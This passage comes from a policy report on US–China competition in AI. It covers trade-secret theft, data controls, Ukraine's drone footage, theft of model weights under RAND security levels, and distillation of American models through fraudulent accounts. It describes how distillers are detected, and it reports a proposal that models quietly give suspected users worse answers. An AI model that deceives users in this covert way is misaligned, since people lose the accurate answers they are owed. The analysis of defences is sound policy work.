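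The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus, and three affiliates. It says MiraclePlus funded Zhisuan, but MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry says the country's progress in AI has nothing to do with stolen secrets.

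The prosecution came far too late to keep the know-how from a rival. Almost three years passed between the last theft and the verdict, and secrets can't be taken back from people who have already read them. Prosecution can still deter others, and Chhabria gave deterrence as one reason for sending Ding to prison. The risk of a year in an American jail may well put off an engineer who could have an honest career at Google, but someone who plans to settle in China before anybody notices has less to fear.

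There is also no public sign that the files helped China much. Zhisuan is defunct, but its failure is only weak evidence that such documents are useless without the team that wrote them, because American prosecutors charged its founder within a year of its creation. Successful thieves also don't appear in court records, so those who reach trial may be the clumsier ones. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria as calling Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

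### Is skill harder to copy than a secret?

Studies of weapons suggest that Zhisuan would have struggled even without the prosecution. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi drew on interviews with American bomb designers. They found that computer programs and test data couldn't replace a designer's judgement, which newcomers learned over years of working alongside experienced colleagues. They argued that if a whole generation stopped designing bombs, some of the skill would disappear and a later generation would have to reinvent it.

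The early history of the bomb supports them to some extent. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945, but it didn't test its own until August 1949. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and needed more than five years to do it, even though British scientists had worked on the American project in person. But both countries also had to build factories to produce plutonium, so a lack of skill explains only part of the delay.

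*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (*International Security*, 2019), argues more broadly that weapons have become so complex that copying them is much harder than it was a century ago. Germany had an answer to Britain's new battleship, HMS Dreadnought, within about three years. China spent far longer on a stealth fighter and made extensive use of cyber espionage, but by the paper's account it still hadn't matched the American F-22. A modern fighter has a huge number of parts that affect one another, so making them work together takes the kind of organisational knowledge described earlier.

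Part of this carries over to AI. A frontier training run uses thousands of chips for months, the work of many teams interacts, and small faults can ruin the run. In July 2026, Interconnects ranked Moonshot's models above those of Google and Meta, even though both companies have far more money and can hire from nearby OpenAI. This strongly suggests that good methods are hard to absorb. Lambert, who visited Moonshot, attributed much of its success to the team's motivation and execution.

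But the same example undermines the idea that tacit knowledge will keep China behind. Moonshot built a good organisation of its own, so it didn't need to transfer a whole one from California. Skill that is hard to copy protects a leader only from rivals who can't develop it themselves, and China has many capable AI researchers.

AI engineers can also learn faster than weapons designers. An aircraft company may wait years to find out whether an engine design works, and the nuclear powers have largely stopped testing bombs. An AI researcher with a new training method can try it on a small model the same week. Much of the knowledge is also in code, which runs the same way in Beijing as in San Francisco, so a shared program can carry details that a blueprint would leave out. These differences probably explain why imitators have needed months to catch up in AI but decades in fighter jets.

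Researchers don't all get the same chance to practise, however, because experiments require chips, and some problems appear only in full-size models. When Lambert joked that an average OpenAI researcher might have the equivalent of a few thousand H100s, the researchers at Moonshot were shocked. Chip controls may therefore slow the growth of skill in China as well as the training of models. If so, they would withhold know-how more effectively than most laws on information.

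### Spillovers run both ways

American companies can copy Chinese methods too, which is one reason Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Researchers also move in both directions. Some have left OpenAI for smaller firms such as France's Mistral, and many others have left universities for the big companies.

Copying also takes time and chips. Even if a Chinese company learned a new training recipe on the day an American model came out, it would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the American company would keep improving in the meantime. Copying doesn't seem to spare imitators most of the research, either. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply copy what others had learned.

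Some ideas are more useful to developers with more compute. The transformer's advantage over earlier designs grows with the amount of compute used to train it, so an idea like this can widen the gap between a large company and a small one even when it is freely published.

This argument assumes that both sides reveal similar amounts. If American companies stop publishing while Chinese companies continue, published ideas will flow mainly to the United States, although Chinese companies can still learn from American products and former employees. Epoch AI's conclusion also concerns a tenfold gap in compute. Between two companies with similar numbers of chips, a few months' lead in methods could decide which has the better model.

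AI systems may eventually do much of the research themselves. The leading companies can already run more copies of the best models on their own research problems than their rivals can, and Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that this helped noticeably but hadn't yet changed the competition. If models take on more of the research, a company will need fewer skilled people and more chips, and a rival that obtained the model would also get much of the skill.

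## Can datasets be kept from rivals?

An AI company with plenty of chips and skilled engineers still needs data to train on. Many people have called data "the new oil", which implies that the countries with the most data will be powerful. The investor Kai-Fu Lee went further and called China "the new Saudi Arabia". CSET's *Messier than Oil* quoted that line in 2020 to dispute it.

The comparison is a poor one, mainly because oil is rival and data isn't. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, built a model of what this means for companies. In its simplest version, a company's output Y depends on its labour L and the data D it can use:

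Y = D^η × L

Here η measures how much data matters. Suppose η is 0.1 and ten carmakers have equal amounts of driving data, all of it useful to each of them. If they pool it, each has ten times as much data, and output per worker rises by about 26 percent (10^0.1 ≈ 1.26) without anyone collecting more. Companies may still hoard their data for fear of helping a competitor overtake them. A government that tries to keep data from a rival by stopping its own companies and allies from sharing it gives up the same kind of gain.

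Data is also tied to particular tasks, unlike oil, which almost any economy can use. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of the CSET paper, gives the example of a self-driving tank, which would learn nothing about crossing a shelled field from recordings of civilian traffic. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, preferred to compare data to mineral ore, according to War on the Rocks. Like ore, most data needs processing, because somebody has to clean and label it before a model can learn much from it.

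Each extra piece of data also tends to help less than the one before. Jones and Tonetti cite a study of Amazon's sales forecasts, which improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data on a product, so doubling the improvement took four times as many weeks. For language models, DeepMind researchers estimated in 2022 that ten times as much text roughly halves the part of a model's error that comes from having too little text.

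Much of that text is available to everyone. Common Crawl, an American non-profit, has copied billions of web pages and lets anyone download them, including developers in China. A filtered version supplied about 60 percent of GPT-3's training mix. Websites can ask crawlers not to copy their pages, and *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Longpre and colleagues, found that more than a quarter of the most important sources in one widely used collection had done so. But crawlers can ignore these requests, and the requests don't affect existing copies.

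### When a dataset stays exclusive

Some data is much easier to guard than an idea. In a 2019 working paper, Jones and Tonetti note that a company can encrypt a very large dataset and monitor who uses it, which it can't do with what its engineers know. Machine learning is public knowledge, for example, but each self-driving car company keeps its driving data private.

A dataset is hardest to replace when it records something that only its holder can observe. TSMC's records of which chips failed, and why, come from production lines that no Chinese company has. An American hospital can keep its scans private too, but China has many hospitals of its own, so withholding American scans denies it little.

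Labelling can also be a barrier, though usually a modest one for a large state. If a doctor earning $120 an hour needs five minutes to label a scan, labelling a million scans costs $10 million. The Chinese government could afford that, even if a start-up might not.

Data that goes out of date quickly is easier to withhold, because a thief who copies it once soon needs a newer copy. The holder can also share it for a while and then stop providing updates.

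Guarding data also slows down its holder. C4ISRNet's *Want better AI for the DoD?* (2021) acknowledged that leaked training data could help an adversary reverse-engineer military algorithms, but it also described a Pentagon team whose data requests took months, even when they came from senior leaders. The Defense Innovation Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, still found that access to data was the central obstacle to using it. These obstacles matter a good deal if Goldman and Grossman (2026) are right that militaries gain an advantage by collecting and processing data, building models from it and putting them into use, and that merely racing to deploy AI is a mistake.

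### Does China have a data advantage?

The usual argument for a Chinese data advantage is that China has more people and fewer privacy protections. Ryseff (2020), in *The United States Can Only Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies*, attributes this view to Chinese AI experts, who expected the advantage to last. CSET also cited China's surveillance system and its government's access to companies' data.

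CSET doubted that any of this would help much in military AI. It argued that the advantage in a given application goes to the country that first has suitable data cleaned, labelled and ready for training, and that commercial data transfers poorly to military operations. It also suggested that new methods might make large real-world datasets less important. The paper predates ChatGPT, so it says little about general models that companies and armies can both use.

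Later research did find an advantage in one field. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied Chinese facial recognition companies with police contracts. Companies whose contracts gave them access to more surveillance data later produced more software, including commercial products. In this field, the government had the data that companies needed and let them use it.

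There is no sign of a similar advantage in language models. China has about four times as many people as the United States, but four times as much data would raise output by only 15 percent in the example above (4^0.1 ≈ 1.15). Much of what Chinese people write is in apps such as WeChat, which ordinary web crawlers can't read. According to W3Techs, which surveys websites, about half of all sites are in English and fewer than 2 percent are in Chinese.

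In *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, Marty and Warin (2025) argue that data and compute together are the decisive assets, because proprietary datasets and huge computing clusters keep newcomers out. They acknowledge the opposing view that open data, data markets and synthetic data let smaller companies compete. China's experience supports their argument better on compute than on data. Chinese developers have stayed roughly half a year behind the leaders, and they mostly cite chips when they explain their delays.

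### Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukraine has years of recordings from a large modern war, which neither Washington nor Beijing can easily collect. Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, reports more than two million hours of drone footage, with over five terabytes added every day.

Several organisations hold parts of Ukraine's battlefield data. The defence ministry runs Avengers Labs, a platform with more than five million labelled frames, mostly from its battle management system, DELTA. A separate platform, the Dataroom, uses software from the American company Palantir. More than 100 Ukrainian companies had access to the Dataroom by June, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* (2026). The public documents don't show who has which rights to the data.

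Organisations outside the government also hold battlefield footage. A Ukrainian non-profit called OCHI had collected two million hours of it by late 2024, according to The Express Tribune's *Ukraine collects 2 million hours of drone footage to train AI* (2024). The American start-up Enabled Intelligence offers half a million hours for AI training, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine gives allies thousands of hours of battlefield footage* (2026). The ministry can therefore control its own labelled collection much better than it can control footage of the war in general.

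Ukraine announced in March 2026 that it would let allies train AI models on its data. Britain became the first foreign partner in August, and up to 12 British companies are to get access to the Avengers Labs platform. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026) reports that the companies must first pass Ukrainian export-control checks. They can train models on the platform but can't download the data, which Ukraine anonymises and releases only after a delay. Denmark signed a similar agreement in November, and LB.ua reports that Denmark can use the resulting models in its own defence projects.

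In this arrangement Ukraine never has to hand over a copy of its data, which avoids Arrow's problem that a single sale can end the seller's monopoly. Ukraine can also end a partner's access and keep the newest footage to itself. But each trained model that leaves the platform contains some information from the data. The finished model runs on the drone's own computer, so Russian soldiers who recover a crashed drone might also recover the model.

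Ukraine gives companies free access to the data. In return, they must give its army licences for any software they develop with it, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which retells a *New York Times* report. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, called the data one of Ukraine's "cards" in negotiations (see The Decoder's *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage*). Ukraine depends on foreign aid, so it has good reason to bargain with the data and would gain little from keeping it entirely to itself.

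So far, the data has mainly been used to train systems that recognise targets. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) cites the defence ministry's claim that these systems analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70 percent of enemy targets in real time. The 70 percent figure is hard to assess without knowing how often the systems raise false alarms, or how the ministry counted the targets they missed. LB.ua reports that three products developed on the platform are already in use at the front. The first British-Ukrainian competition is for models that help drones work when their connection to operators or satellite navigation is poor.

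By CSET's reasoning, the data should be most useful in a war like the one in Ukraine. Pictures of Russian tanks in Ukrainian snow would help Poland more than Taiwan, where much of the fighting would be at sea.

Russia also collects military data for AI, and outsiders don't know whether it shares this data with China, Iran or North Korea, according to UNIAN, another Ukrainian outlet. Russian recordings show Ukrainian forces using Western equipment, which might interest Chinese planners more than anything in Avengers Labs. If Russia shares them, Ukraine can't keep comparable data from China.

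### What data-export laws protect

The United States and China both restrict sending data abroad, but mostly for reasons other than denying each other training material. The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, in effect since April 2025, prohibits some transactions that would give China, Russia and four other countries access to Americans' personal data, and allows others only with security measures. The rule applies, for example, to precise location data from more than 1,000 devices and to genetic data on more than 100 people, even if the seller has removed the names.

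This rule is mainly a counter-intelligence measure. Location records can show which phones spend the day at a missile base and where they go at night, and health or financial records can help a foreign agency blackmail an official. The order behind the rule also mentions that such data could help rivals develop AI, but the rule leaves out most of what a language model needs, such as published text and data that isn't about individuals. An American broker can still sell the same location records to another American company, so the rule isn't a general privacy law.

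The National Institutes of Health came closer to keeping training data from rivals in April 2025, when it barred institutions in China and several other countries from its controlled-access databases. These databases include genetic data that medical AI researchers use.

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 protects individuals, though mostly from companies and much less from the state. The Data Security Law of the same year protects "important data", meaning data whose exposure could harm national security, the economy or public health. A company needs an official security assessment before it sends abroad any important data, or personal data on more than a million people in a year.

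These laws can deny training data to foreigners even when that isn't their purpose. Elon Musk told investors in January 2025 that China wouldn't let Tesla send its driving videos out of the country, while the US government wouldn't let Tesla train its system in China. Tesla instead used, in part, videos of Chinese streets that it found on the internet. The two governments' restrictions made Tesla's work harder but didn't stop it.

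### Data that companies make or buy

Developers increasingly make synthetic data, which comes from a simulation or another model instead of from observing the world. In its 2025 technical report on Kimi K2, Moonshot described a model that answered 23.8 percent of questions correctly on a factual test after training on the same texts ten times. The score was 28.9 percent when the model instead trained once on each of ten rewritten versions. The rewriting required no new sources but took extra compute, so the method suits companies with many chips better than those with few.

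Synthetic data made by rewriting existing text can't add facts that nobody has recorded. Simulations have the same limit, since a programmer who has never seen a new Russian drone can't reproduce it accurately. Synthetic data is therefore a better substitute for ordinary text than for observations from a battlefield or a factory.

A training environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of an online shop or a piece of software with bugs to fix, together with a program that scores the model's attempts. Each attempt produces new training data. DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how well this can work for maths and coding problems by training a version of R1 to reason without showing it any worked solutions written by people. For such tasks, developers mainly need good problems, reliable scoring and enough compute for millions of attempts.

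Human experts write many of the problems, and American companies pay a lot for them. Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and programmers for this work, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, or about $550 million a year. In September 2025, *The Information* reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Alibaba could afford to spend that much, but it would be a serious expense for a start-up like Moonshot.

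Suppliers of such data also learn what their customers are working on. Reuters reported that Google had planned to pay the labelling company Scale AI about $200 million in 2025, but prepared to stop using Scale after Meta bought 49 percent of it that June.

China is trying to build up its own data industry with state support. It has designated seven cities as centres for data labelling, and the government wants the labelling industry to grow by more than 20 percent a year until 2027. The National Data Administration said that by mid-2025 the country had more than 35,000 "high-quality" datasets totalling over 400 petabytes. As CSET's criticism of raw totals suggests, these figures are a poor guide to whether the datasets are useful for training a frontier model. A smaller set of difficult, well-checked problems may be more useful.

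Chinese companies can probably produce many of those problems themselves. China has plenty of mathematicians and programmers, and a proof is equally valid in both countries. The companies would find it harder to recreate the work of an American law firm or hospital. The Justice Department's rule doesn't cover maths problems or simulated offices, so American developers rely mainly on secrecy to protect them. Developers can keep the problems on their own servers, but a model's answers still show its users some of what the model learned from those problems.

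## Can a trained model be kept from rivals?

A rival that obtains a trained model gets much of what the developer got from its chips, engineers and data, without paying for them. Rivals can obtain a closed model's capabilities in two ways, by stealing its weights or by training another model on its answers to their questions. There is no publicly confirmed case of a foreign state stealing a frontier model's weights. But American companies and security agencies say that Chinese developers have collected millions of answers from the companies' models, and the dispute is mostly about how much this has helped.

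### Stealing the weights

A model's weights take up very little space relative to their value. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Interconnects. At one byte each, they make a 2.8-terabyte file, which fits on a single portable drive. A few dozen chips may be enough to run a copy.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets everything the model can do. They can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and they can run it without the separate filters that the developer uses. As with a downloaded open-weight model, they don't get the training data or the method used to train it.

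A stolen model also becomes outdated. Suppose China is six months behind and steals the best American model. It catches up that day, then falls another day behind every day. Six months later, its own models would have reached the stolen model's level anyway. One theft therefore gains the thief roughly as much time as it was behind, unless the stolen model also speeds up its research.

A developer can't simply lock the file in a vault, because serving customers means loading the weights onto machines in many data centres. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, sets out five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker:

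| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
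| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

To protect weights from criminals and insiders, RAND recommends that developers keep all copies on a few closely monitored systems, give far fewer employees access, and hire outsiders to test the defences. SL5 requires much more, including networks with no outside connection, hardware that protects the weights even while the model is running, and physical limits on how fast data can leave. At one megabyte a second, transferring K3's weights out would take more than a month. RAND expected some of these measures to take about five years, and thought developers would probably need help from the government's security agencies.

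Most of what outsiders know about the companies' security comes from the companies. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had added more than 100 security controls for its new model, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It designed them to protect against criminal groups and most other attackers, but said they didn't cover states that specifically target the company. That is roughly SL3, although the two standards don't match exactly. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had also tightened its security, with fingerprint scans and computers cut off from the internet. Neither account shows whether the defences would stop a determined intelligence agency.

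Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels in its safety framework, and has pointed out that one company's security achieves little if others with similar models are careless. Suppose four American companies have equally good models, and each has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one loses its weights is 34 percent. If one company cuts its own risk to 1 percent, that chance only falls to 28 percent. If all four do, it falls to 4 percent.

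The publicly known leaks came from people with permission to use the models. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online about a week later. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a version of a Mistral model. Both models were well behind the frontier, but foreign agencies can also recruit people with access.

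According to CNN, Google's threat intelligence team warned in September 2026 that hackers were targeting proprietary models and source code, and it listed weights among the high-value targets for espionage. Criminals also steal the digital keys that customers use to reach a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who used a stolen key for about three weeks. Stolen weights are harder to contain, because the developer can't disable a copied file the way it can cancel a key once it notices the theft. The export rule on weights, which the government has since withdrawn, would have covered legal transfers and done little about theft.

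### Learning from a model's answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. In the original form of distillation, a "student" model learns to match all of a "teacher" model's probabilities, which contain more information than the word the teacher outputs. Outsiders usually see only the words, so Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for training on a competitor's answers, though almost everyone uses the term.

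The student's developer collects questions together with the teacher's answers, and then adjusts the student's weights to make those answers more likely. For an answer of T words, the training program tries to reduce

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(wordₜ)

where p(wordₜ) is the probability the student gives to the teacher's word number t, having seen the question and the words before it. If the student gives each of the teacher's words a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. If training raises this to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.7.

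A student model can learn more from answers that include the teacher model's reasoning, because they show the steps as well as the result. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts or write new exercises for it.

Chinese researchers have described some of this work openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one November 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The team also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original research.

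American developers distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but object when competitors distil them. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' answers to develop competing models, and Anthropic's terms do the same unless a developer has permission.

### What the Americans allege

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, or about 1 percent, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three.

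Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the companies got access through resellers. It linked the accounts to the companies using network addresses and other technical data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a House committee the same month, according to Just Security.

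The numbers have since grown. The radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reports that in September, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, which averages about one exchange per account every 100 seconds if spread evenly over 24 hours.

On 8 September 2026 the US government largely endorsed the US companies' complaints. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, and it called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development.

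The advisory bases that last claim on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. These show how much the companies wanted the data, but not how much the data improved their models.

Some of its details are also hard to accept as written. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of the 12 came out after DeepSeek had first released both V3, in December 2024, and R1, in January 2025. Three of them, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after the period the advisory gives. DeepSeek kept releasing updated versions under both names, which may explain part of the mismatch. But the last R1 update was in May 2025, before these three came out, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions of V3.

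The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download. It also includes Claude Fable 5, which the agencies say contributed significant data to Kimi K3. Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 on 9 June, and K3 came out about five weeks later, on 16 July. That is enough time to use Fable's answers in the last stages of training, but not to build a model of K3's size around them.

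### The Chinese reply

China's embassy in Washington called the accusations a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry, and a foreign ministry spokeswoman called them unfounded. According to a Wall Street Journal explainer in Hindustan Times, the companies haven't directly denied distilling, although a Moonshot executive said K3's performance came from fundamental innovations, not copying.

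In private, Chinese officials have taken a different position. A US official told Reuters that at talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no firm commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

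China's commerce ministry also accused American companies of distilling Chinese models, according to unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾 研究* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example, citing a claim that the American start-up Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. Moonshot publishes K2.5's weights, though, and most developers consider distilling an open-weight model acceptable. The countercharge shows that distillation is normal, but it doesn't address the complaint about fake accounts.

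### How much does distillation explain?

The best public experiment comes from DeepSeek, which used its reasoning model R1 to train several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models. Epoch AI compares their scores on two sets of maths problems (AIME and MATH) and a set of difficult science questions (GPQA):

| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
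| Qwen-32B (student) | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen-14B (student) | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-7B (student) | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen-1.5B (student) | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept about nine-tenths of R1's score on AIME. This is more impressive than the sizes in the table suggest, because R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one word. The smallest student kept most of the score on MATH but just over a third on AIME. Small models can learn routine problems from a teacher much more easily than hard ones.

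Distillation requires only modest amounts of data. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and that MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude. That would average about 7,700 tokens for each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges, which is plausible for long programming tasks. At the same average, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain only 1.2 billion tokens.

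These results don't show that a company can build a frontier model this way. Alibaba had already trained the Qwen models on enormous amounts of text, and distillation only added to what they could do. Epoch AI also found that the savings depend heavily on the test. The students reached their MATH scores with a hundredth or less of the compute that their initial training would otherwise have needed, but on GPQA the saving was only several-fold. Students may also do well on the tests their developers trained them for and worse on everything else. Reasoning well across many kinds of task still requires training by trial and error, which takes chips.

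Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company get close to the frontier with several times less compute, but not ten times less, though it calls its evidence patchy. Olmo 3, an American open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its training, so the sixfold saving is an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

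An Anthropic executive estimated in July that distillation had cut China's lag from 12–18 months to roughly six to nine. The lag formula from the section on chip controls can convert this estimate into a saving in compute. Assuming, for illustration, that the leader triples its compute every year, a twofold saving shortens a rival's lag by about eight months, and a fourfold saving shortens it by 15. The executive's claim therefore corresponds to a saving of about twofold, which is less than Epoch AI's "several-fold". If the saving were fourfold, China would be nearly two years behind without distillation, instead of about seven months. Even by the executive's estimate, factors other than distillation explain most of China's progress.

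Nathan Lambert goes further, writing in Interconnects that distillation contributed to Kimi K3 "at most to a relatively small degree" and that Moonshot is solving many of the same problems as OpenAI and Anthropic. K3 was already close to the best American models, so it probably had less left to learn from them than DeepSeek did in 2024. Dean Ball of OpenAI, whose employer would benefit from the opposite conclusion, also thinks distillation may have helped Chinese companies earlier but isn't the main reason for their recent advances. But a US official told Reuters that Washington believes distillation is the main reason.

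The effects of making distillation harder are the strongest evidence that it still matters. A source in The Business Times partly blamed better safeguards for the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5. A researcher at a large Chinese technology company said that data that used to take one attempt to obtain may now take ten, according to unwire.hk, and someone in the AI data business thought the effect might be greater than that of the chip controls. After OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, it reportedly started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead (Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). The switch suggests that Moonshot found distillation valuable.

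These accounts come from anonymous sources and don't really contradict Lambert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, interviewed by Lin for *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, expects the safeguards to affect mainly the later refinement of models and the smaller releases between flagships. Limits on rented chips affect the long initial training runs. So distillation probably saves Chinese developers several months of work in the last stages of developing models that they can build themselves.

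### Making the answers less useful

A developer can try to detect distillers and cut them off. The signs include accounts that are active around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their limit almost immediately, and coordinated activity across many accounts. No single request looks suspicious, so the developer has to find patterns across accounts, and sometimes across companies.

Attempts to detect distillation can flag more honest customers than distillers. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent accounts used for distillation, and its detector catches 95 percent of the fraudulent accounts while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It will flag about 22,800 fraudulent accounts and 99,800 honest ones.

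This matters because the agencies suggest giving suspects worse answers without telling them. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, a developer could limit how deeply the model reasons, make its style inconsistent, or quietly switch the suspect to a weaker model. It could also add random noise to every answer, though that makes the model less accurate for everyone. Secrecy makes the method more effective because a distiller may waste months training on poor data before noticing. It would also frustrate an honest customer whose account was among the 99,800.

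Hiding the model's reasoning affects fewer people. OpenAI and Anthropic show users a summary of it or nothing, and they have strengthened the protection of the full version. OpenAI reported in November that its testers extracted reasoning from earlier requests in 54 percent of attempts on GPT-6 Astra, but in only 0.2 percent on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent. But hiding the reasoning also prevents honest users, including safety researchers, from seeing exactly how the model reached its answer.

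Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that its new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. The two ends of that range could have very different results. If MiniMax took 100 billion tokens before, a 90 percent cut would leave it 10 billion, more than twice what was enough to distil R1. A 99 percent cut would leave it 1 billion, which is probably too little. However, Anthropic is reporting on its own defences, and distillers have had little time to adapt.

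Some routes are almost impossible to close. Tom's Hardware notes that developers can buy records of conversations from services whose customers were allowed to use the model, and those conversations would not look suspicious at the time. Moonshot's reported move to Google and Meta shows the same weakness as with stolen weights, since a distiller needs only one good teacher model that it can still access.

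### Laws and sanctions

Distillation may not be theft. Legal specialists told the Wall Street Journal that a model's answers probably don't count as intellectual property in the way a book does, and that a student model learns from them without copying them directly. An American company could sue for breach of its terms of service, but it would struggle to prove who was behind a foreign reseller's accounts, and its model would no longer be competitive by the time the case ended.

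Congress is considering penalties for model theft. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) aims to stop foreign adversaries from extracting key technical features of closed, American-owned models. It would require official assessments of such attacks, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 in April (IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*). In August a bipartisan group of senators introduced their own bill, the BLADE Act (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026)).

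The House bill's definition of the offence is a weak point. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a technology policy institute, generally supports the bill but objects that it relies too heavily on violations of terms of service. Companies write those terms and can change them at any time, so a broad definition would let a developer decide what counts as a national security offence.

The executive branch already has the power to impose sanctions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that they would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to theft. But *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government still hadn't put any company on the Entity List for distillation. The reason may be fear of raising tensions with Beijing, which had earlier led the government to put off listing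 DeepSeek.

In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He adds that a ban that worked would protect two or three leading companies from every smaller American developer. He wants the government to punish fraud, such as fake accounts and disguised identities, rather than ban the technique. This seems right, partly because investigators can link an account to a false identity more easily than they can link a model's skill to a particular set of answers. Fedasiuk expects that even successful enforcement would only slow Chinese progress.

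### Keeping the model back

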